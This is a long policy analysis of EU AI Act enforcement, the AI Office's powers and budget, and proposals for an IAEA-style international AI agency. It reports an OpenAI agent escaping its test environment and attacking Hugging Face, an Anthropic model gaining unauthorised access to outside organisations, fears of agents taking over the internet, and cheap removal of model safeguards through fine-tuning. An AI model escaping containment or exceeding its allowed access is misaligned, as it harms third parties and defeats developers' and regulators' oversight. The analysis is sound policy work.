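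TIME took this as a sign that the lobbying had worked, which is plausible, but the amendment would have covered many harmless uses, and Parliament had other reasons to drop it. Parliament also added duties specifically for foundation models, which OpenAI disliked. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, about a week after he had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. He withdrew the threat within days. The licences he had proposed to the Senate were for future models, whereas the European duties would have covered ChatGPT.

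In the autumn of 2023, two young European AI companies pressed for lighter rules. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of Mistral's advisers. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, similarly wanted the law to focus on specific uses.

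The French and German governments soon took nearly the same position. The companies probably had some influence on them, but both governments also wanted domestic AI companies for their own economic reasons. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained because Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the large American companies.

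Trade associations supported the three governments. In November 2023, DigitalEurope, whose members include Google, Apple and SAP, joined other technology associations in asking for only transparency duties. Like Mistral, they argued that heavy rules would push innovation out of Europe. The final law went further than they wanted, though most of its strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

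There is little evidence of lobbying on the Office's form. The clearest public example is an open letter from June 2023, in which more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus criticised Parliament's version of the Act. They mainly wanted to keep detailed duties out of the law. They proposed that it state only broad principles, which an expert EU regulatory body would apply in dialogue with business, but they did not say whether this body should be an agency or part of the Commission.

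The best-known accounts of the lobbying barely cover whether companies wanted the Office inside the Commission. Some may have raised the question privately, but other causes are enough to explain the outcome. The governments did not want to pay for an agency or lose control to one, and the Commission was ready to do the work. Companies could still influence the Office indirectly by lobbying for weaker duties, which would have given any supervisor less to do.

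### The four texts compared

| Text | Supervisor | Independence | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | National authorities, with an advisory AI Board | The Commission chairs the Board and provides its staff | National authorities inspect and fine; the Board gives opinions; no rules for general-purpose models |
| Council position, December 2022 | National authorities, with a stronger AI Board | Governments choose the Board's members and one of them chairs it; the Commission has no vote | National authorities inspect and fine; the Board can support joint investigations if they agree |
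| Parliament position, June 2023 | National authorities, with an AI Office to coordinate them | The Office has legal personality and its own director; the Commission has no vote on its board | National authorities inspect and fine; the Office mediates, coordinates and monitors foundation models |
| Final Act, 2024 | The Commission, through the AI Office, for general-purpose models; national authorities for most AI systems | The Office is part of a Commission department; governments control the advisory AI Board | The Commission can investigate, evaluate and fine model developers; national authorities enforce most other rules |

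## The AI Office's powers and how they have changed

The AI Office opened in February 2024. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Office had no power to compel developers until 2 August 2026 and relied on their cooperation in the meantime. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

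Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk must also deal with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Four powers over model developers

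| Article | What the Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code | The developer's information was insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk |
| 93 | Demand compliance or new safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
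| 101 | Prepare a fine, which the Commission imposes | The developer broke the rules deliberately or through negligence |

Under Article 93, the Office can demand new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is harsher. A court would probably still want strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

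A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Lawfare puts Alphabet's maximum at more than €9 billion. Article 101 also allows the full 3% for developers that withhold information or access, although Lawfare gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for those offences.

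A developer can release a model without a licence, and the Office has to act if it wants the model off the market. The EU therefore has a conditional prohibition, like the one in Anthropic's June plan, except that the Commission may use its own judgement about the risk.

### From an alert to a fine

The Office takes advice from the AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel. The panel matters most in individual cases because it can formally alert the Office about a model. In June 2026, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts to two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts may not work for a model developer during their term and must publicly declare their interests, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* explains.

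Suppose the panel suspects that a model on sale in the EU can guide untrained people through making a dangerous virus.

1. The panel sends the Office an alert with its reasons (Article 90). The Office informs the AI Board. It may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.
2. The Office asks the developer for its test results and a description of its safeguards.
3. If the answers leave doubts, the Office consults the Board and evaluates the model. It can appoint members of the panel to do the testing.
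4. The Office discusses the results with the developer, which may offer to repair its filter. The Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can demand the repair or have the model withdrawn from the EU.
5. If the developer has broken the rules or refused to cooperate, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its reply and decides on a fine. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

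A developer that tested its model carefully and cooperated might have to withdraw the model but pay no fine. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Office imposes a measure, though the Office can skip this step in an emergency. The Act sets no deadline for the investigation as a whole, so a cautious Office could take years.

### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, gives the Office a report on each new model and reports serious incidents. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

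Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show that it does so without relying on the code. According to Lawfare, the Commission has told companies that have not signed the code to expect more requests for information. Signing gives a company only limited protection, because it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act.

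### Staff and budget

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 employees, only five more than planned in 2024. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team 34. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, counted only about 35 people on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

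Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's 2025 budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the UK's institute started. At least two of the Office's employees moved to the UK institute that year. The EU was about to gain the power to demand models for testing, which the UK lacked, but it had less money to use that power.

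The Office can get some expertise from outside. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps the Commission department that the Office belongs to, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

### The first four months of enforcement

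On 24 August 2026 the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of them, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Forkast dates the requests to 29 August and reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There were two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency.

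The Office called these letters "simple" requests. In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the term has the same meaning here, the Office began with its mildest tool and could still issue a binding demand later. That was a sensible way for a small staff to learn which companies had prepared.

Two incidents in the summer made the work more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He also mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had not previously raised in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen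 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. It is unclear whether these were separate from the August requests. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under its new powers over models.

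Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before that point. OpenAI could argue that an agent's escape from a test falls under the exemption. The Commission could answer by citing Article 55, which explicitly requires developers of models with systemic risk to also reduce risks that arise from a model's "development".

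The Commission's argument is stronger if the models involved were already on sale. The exemption is a serious obstacle for an unreleased model. The EU may need to amend the Act to cover internal use, as Amodei has proposed for American law. Timing is also a problem in OpenAI's case, because its agent attacked Hugging Face in July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

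### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The package is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk systems, but it would also expand the Office's supervisory role. The original Act already let the Office monitor an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. Under the proposal, the Office would have sole responsibility for supervising those systems, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

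National governments wanted limits on the AI Office's powers. Their drafts, including the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prepared for a February meeting, let the Office choose whether to investigate a suspected breach and kept several kinds of AI system under national supervision. Parliament wanted the Office to have adequate resources. The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the law took effect on 27 July.

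The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Office most of the powers the Commission wanted. Companies in the same corporate group count as one developer, so a group cannot avoid the Office's oversight by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries. The exceptions to the Office's powers cover products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

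| Example | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank applicants | National authority for the employer, AI Office for OpenAI |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A medical device that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model | National authority |

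The Office now has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over the models inside them. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the national police if the company resists. They may need a national judge's permission. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. The articles on general-purpose models provide for neither inspections of premises nor daily penalties. An inspector could enter OpenAI's office in Dublin to investigate ChatGPT, but not to check whether OpenAI had tested the underlying model properly. Inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas in either case.

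The text also gives the Office something close to a licensing role. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before anyone can sell them, and the Office will be responsible for that assessment when it supervises the system. Approved private bodies will carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf. Because of the exceptions, this will mostly affect biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and only from December 2027.

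The governments kept the wording that lets the Office decide whether to investigate. There is a good case for this discretion, since a small staff has to set priorities, but it also makes politically awkward cases easier to avoid. As one safeguard, a national authority can ask the Office to look into a system, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act and give reasons if it will not. Parliament got a clause promising the Office "adequate resources", but the clause includes no figure and does not bind the EU's yearly budget negotiations.

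### Trade pressure on the Commission

The evidence that trade negotiations affect enforcement comes from the EU's digital platform laws, which the Commission has enforced for longer than the AI Act. In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Bertuzzi (2026) recalls 2025 media reports claiming that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a penalty against Google because it might endanger a trade agreement.

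In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters measured enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. After President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Commission's overall activity under the law rose by 18%, but its formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. This is consistent with the Commission continuing to work on cases but avoiding finishing them, though some of the fall could reflect when cases were ready.

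The Commission does not always give in. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine against Google, and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found no evidence so far that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, but noted that improper inaction is hard to prove. It also described the opposite danger, that the Commission might punish foreign companies to help European ones. The AI Office faces this danger because it must also promote European AI.

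The Digital Services Act requires "complete independence" of national authorities but sets no similar requirement for the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an agency might help. The EU gains *B* from enforcing a rule and loses *D* from a trade war, where *D* is larger than *B*. If the United States can convincingly threaten to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with *B* − *D*, a net loss, while doing nothing leaves it with zero. The Commission therefore backs down. If an agency that the Commission cannot instruct makes the decision instead, the EU cannot back down. The United States would then suffer the losses of a trade war if it retaliated, without changing the agency's decision.

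The argument works only if Washington believes that the agency is outside the Commission's control. Bruegel cites research on competition authorities that found the benefit of independence disappeared when governments kept some control in practice. An agency would also protect decisions in individual cases better than it would protect the rules, because the United States could press the EU to change the law instead of pressing it to drop a case. The Commission would still propose such changes, and the Digital Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to law.

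### Calls for an independent agency, and the replies

Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (September 2025) argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Bruegel's March 2026 paper recommended an agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act, because AI rules were still changing and the Commission would lose the experts it needed to revise them. The paper argued that the *Meroni* doctrine would probably be less of an obstacle for AI than for the Digital Markets Act, since much of the work under the AI Act consists of technical checks.

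*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes an agency that would also cover AI. Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's parliamentary office, and Koomen, an independent analyst, would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes, rather than found a new body. The converted agency would have 450 to 500 employees, most of them from the Commission's existing enforcement teams. About 140 would work on general-purpose models and data processing, ten for each supervised company. Fees from companies would cover part of the cost, and an independent executive board would decide on fines.

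The proposal's answer to Bruegel's objection is that the rules on AI models will already have applied for two years by 2028. This is only partly convincing. The rules are unstable mainly because the technology keeps changing, and it is unlikely to have stopped by then. The proposal deals with the objection better by leaving policy with the Commission, which would still decide which models count as having systemic risk. But a foreign government could then press the Commission not to classify a company's model that way, and if the Commission gave in, the agency could not enforce the stricter duties against the company.

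Zenner and Koomen expect the Commission to resist losing these powers. They say Commission insiders defend the present arrangement by citing the benefits of keeping policy and enforcement in one institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams that supervise platforms have struggled to coordinate even on a shared problem like deepfakes. National governments may be becoming less resistant, since Bruegel reports that ministers from 13 countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025.

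An AI agency founded in 2024 would probably have changed little in 2026. Judging by the slow start of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, it would hardly have been ready by August 2026, so the Commission would have had to start enforcement anyway. The first requests for information would probably have looked much the same.

If the evidence later supported recalling an American company's model during a tariff dispute, a commissioner would have reasons to wait that have nothing to do with the model. An agency's board would have far fewer such reasons. An agency with income from fees could also hire without waiting for the EU budget. Developers of general-purpose models now pay no regular supervisory fee. An agency therefore seems worth preparing, even though moving the Office's few experts now would interrupt its first investigations.

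In the meantime, a smaller reform could make it harder for the Office to drop a case quietly for the sake of a trade agreement. The Act requires the Office to give a national authority its reasons for not acting on a request about an AI system, but contains no similar duty when the Scientific Panel sends an alert about a model. The reform would require the Office to publish its reasons for not acting on these alerts, with confidential details removed.

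The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and resources, a year before it reports on whether an agency is needed. Zenner and Koomen want legislators to decide sooner, during the negotiations on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, because the next budget negotiations will come seven years later.

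## Proposals for an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI

The EU can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it cannot stop a company in the United States or China from training one. Every national regulator has the same problem, because a stolen model or a cyberattack easily crosses borders. Since 2023 OpenAI has repeatedly asked for an international body to deal with this, usually citing the IAEA as an example. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has more recently asked for coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments.

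### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. Under the statute, the agency helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. In return, those countries let inspectors check that the help serves no military purpose. These checks, which the agency calls "safeguards", at first covered only the reactors and materials that a state had agreed to submit.

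The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly extended safeguards. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs an agreement that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. In return, these members get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

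The inspectors' main method resembles bookkeeping. A state reports how much nuclear material each facility holds, and the inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should end with 110 kg. If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find 102 kg, 8 kg is missing. The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity" because a state might be able to make a bomb from it. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month.

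Accounting is less reliable in large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

Accounting also cannot reveal a site that a state has never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same complex they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that about 140 states have brought into force. These states must report on more of their nuclear industry, including research and uranium mines. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material.

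If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Council took no action after the board reported Syria in 2011. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members, so each can veto a resolution against itself or an ally.

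The agency has no power to disarm these five, which choose the civil facilities they open to inspectors. It also cannot force its way into a building in any country. In 1992 its samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the agency in 1994, expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency's director general said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating*.

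### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made its first and most detailed request on 22 May 2023, six days after the US Senate hearing, when Sam Altman and two other founders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking computing and energy use would help it find the projects.

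Companies would begin by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The agency would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave issues such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Smaller models would need no licences or audits. The founders also suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability, with a new organisation backing the agreement. OpenAI returned to the idea of capability limits in November 2026.

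Altman raised the comparison again at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said the world may need "something like an IAEA", and above all one that could respond quickly to changing circumstances. He thought early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

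In May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He spoke hours before President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and thought the United States could use its lead in AI to create the body. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists the body's reported tasks as developing safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating policy on high-risk deployments, but does not list inspection.

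Altman and Pachocki (2026) made a stronger request on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could keep up. The plan also makes an automated AI researcher one of the main goals of OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist, and predicts that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two aims are compatible if, as the plan argues, competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. But that date leaves little time to create the organisation.

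Later in June, Altman discussed the idea with world leaders at a G7 lunch. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes a forum, possibly under American leadership, that could set global standards for advanced models. Altman then set out his version in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that took part and obeyed the rules. Altman also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as examples.

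Altman's offer of access to AI resembles the IAEA's 1957 bargain over nuclear technology. But accepting it would mean joining a system that Americans had largely designed. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and federal work on a national standard, as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

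### Amodei's plan to slow development

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

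His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as in Amodei's November proposal for a federal law, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. This last step does not necessarily require a new agency.

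The proposal in Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI is closer to arms control than to the IAEA's inspections of civil industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* similarly describes the report as a call for multilateral AI arms control.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains why China matters so much to the plan. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were six months and safety work needed a year, China would have to slow down too.

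Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. The objection applies even more strongly to an international agreement, since no government can fine the United States or China.

| Date | Request | What the body could do | Who would take part |
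|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's founders | Inspect, require audits, test, restrict deployment | Every project above a threshold |
| February 2026 | Altman in New Delhi | Coordinate and respond quickly | Not specified |
| May 2026 | Lehane | Set benchmarks, share information, coordinate policy | The United States as leader, with China |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Make it possible to slow development | Not specified |
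| July 2026 | Altman in the Financial Times | Set standards, analyse risks, give access to AI | The United States as leader, with countries and companies that follow the rules |
| September 2026 | Amodei | No body specified; governments would coordinate | Democracies, then authoritarian governments if possible |

OpenAI's requests became more specific about who should lead but less specific about how to enforce the rules. An American-led forum has a practical advantage, because the US government is more likely to join a body it leads. The June request is an exception to the trend on enforcement, because a body that could slow development would have to check that developers had slowed down. That would require at least as much authority as the agency OpenAI wanted in 2023.

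*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. IAEA safeguards check that a state's civil nuclear programme stays civil. Arms-control verification checks that rival states keep an agreement with each other, such as a limit on how many missiles each may have. This second kind can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

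The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have resembled the IAEA, since it was to inspect particular projects against common safety standards. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would need the kind of verification used in arms control, where each side has strong motives to cheat and to accuse the other. Panda adds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and expects the same with AI.

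### A scarce input that inspectors can count

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. Belfield argues that the most advanced chips are an even better input to control. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. The largest training run possible in 2030 might also need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to conceal.

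Belfield proposes two institutions on this basis. An International AI Agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check that each country regulated its frontier developers properly. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, which would first evaluate models together and later try out audits of data centres. States would have a strong reason to join because they could not otherwise buy the chips.

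The comparison works less well once a developer has finished training. Each new bomb needs more plutonium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that people can download smaller models and run them on ordinary computers. They can also remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers did this through OpenAI's own service with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. An agency that looked only for large training runs would not detect this.

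Gomes also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, which is too few for a frontier training run but more than enough to run a stolen model. Gomes therefore wants a body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, with safeguards built into the chips.

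The scarcity of advanced chips is a good reason to expect that inspectors could track frontier training, if they can find the chips and tell what they are being used for. But it doesn't suggest that an agency could control a model after release.

### Civil and military uses

Inspectors can usually tell when nuclear material is becoming suitable for a weapon. The uranium in most power stations contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically need about 90%, so a state that enriched uranium to 60% would have to explain why. AI has no comparable measure, because the same model can find security flaws for a bank or for an army, and counting chips does not show how the model is being used.

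*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It notes that critics of the comparison often contrast AI, a technology with uses throughout the economy, with a narrow class of weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, which makes the related point that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

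An AI agency could avoid the problem by applying the same rules to a model whatever its purpose. The threshold OpenAI proposed in 2023 was based on capability or computing power and did not distinguish between a company's model and an army's. Such a rule would be easier to apply but much harder for governments to accept. The NPT system allows a military exception even for states without nuclear weapons, which may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine's reactor. An AI treaty with no military exception would be stricter than the NPT system, but a broad exception would leave out some of the most dangerous models.

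### What the great powers would gain

In 1946, before the IAEA existed, the United States made a more ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled raw materials such as uranium and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, covered in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, also covered in the review, add that Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty weakened support for it.

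Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the NPT, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Both then had an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei's wish to preserve the democratic lead may be necessary to win support in Washington, but it gives China the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had in 1946. Bauschard warns that China might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before it lost the chance, for instance against Taiwan.

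The two countries do share some interests. Neither wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon, or an AI system to escape its developer's control. Rules that address these dangers and burden both sides about equally, such as requirements to protect models from theft, seem a more promising start than a limit on overall capability.

An agency modelled closely on the IAEA would focus its inspections on the wrong countries. The IAEA applies its strictest safeguards to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states decide what inspectors may see. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China has about 15%. If both had the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, inspectors could demand access to only about a tenth of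 that computing power.

Inspectors would find little to inspect in most other countries. A study cited by Gomes found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and the centres offered AI chips in only 30 of those. These countries might welcome a bargain like the one Altman described, since they would get advanced AI in return for rules that hardly affected them. But they might also resent it. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could deepen inequality between countries, and critics say the same of the nuclear system. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would drive people to use smuggled chips and unmonitored models.

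### An agency that grew stronger

Altman argued in the Financial Times that rivalry between America and China need not rule out an agency, since the IAEA policed civil nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The IAEA began with modest powers. States accepted more intrusive inspections later, once the IAEA had experienced staff and governments had seen what the earlier checks missed.

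The first part of this defence is correct, but it only partly supports Altman's case. The two superpowers cooperated in inspecting other countries, but their own stockpiles grew from roughly 6,000 warheads in 1957 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s, and the IAEA had no power to prevent it. The IAEA's history is encouraging for a body that checks civil developers around the world, but it offers little evidence that an agency could make either great power slow down.

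The second part depends on how much time there is. The NPT took effect 13 years after the IAEA's statute, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the statute. Belfield accepts that AI institutions may take years or decades to build. Even if the danger took ten times as long to arrive as Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, it would come within ten years, before an AI agency developing at the IAEA's pace had reached its equivalent of the NPT. A body that can react quickly, as Altman demands, would address this problem, but governments would have to give it the authority in advance. States have usually accepted stronger nuclear inspections only after a failure, as with Iraq.

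The nuclear system is also in poor condition, which makes it a weaker model for AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. It expresses doubt that the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt in a world with three nuclear "peers". But it reports that concern about AI has led to modest progress outside traditional arms control, and says agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than most.

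### Whether the comparison is useful

Other critics in Hatz's review stress that private companies do much of the work on AI, that experts disagree about the risks, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. Diplomats can learn from the Baruch Plan what to avoid, and ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered that plan. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that anyone should copy the IAEA's design. Hatz also considers it valuable to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

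People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may want inspectors, but they may also want their own side to build advanced AI first. Gibbons recalls that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for advanced AI.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. The IAEA's methods support this view. Its inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material that each state keeps under national law, so they would have little to examine in a state that kept none. An AI inspector would similarly need American law to require developers to keep records of their training runs and to open their data centres. Companies that want an international agency could show they are serious by supporting such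 a law now.

### A member that trains a military model in secret

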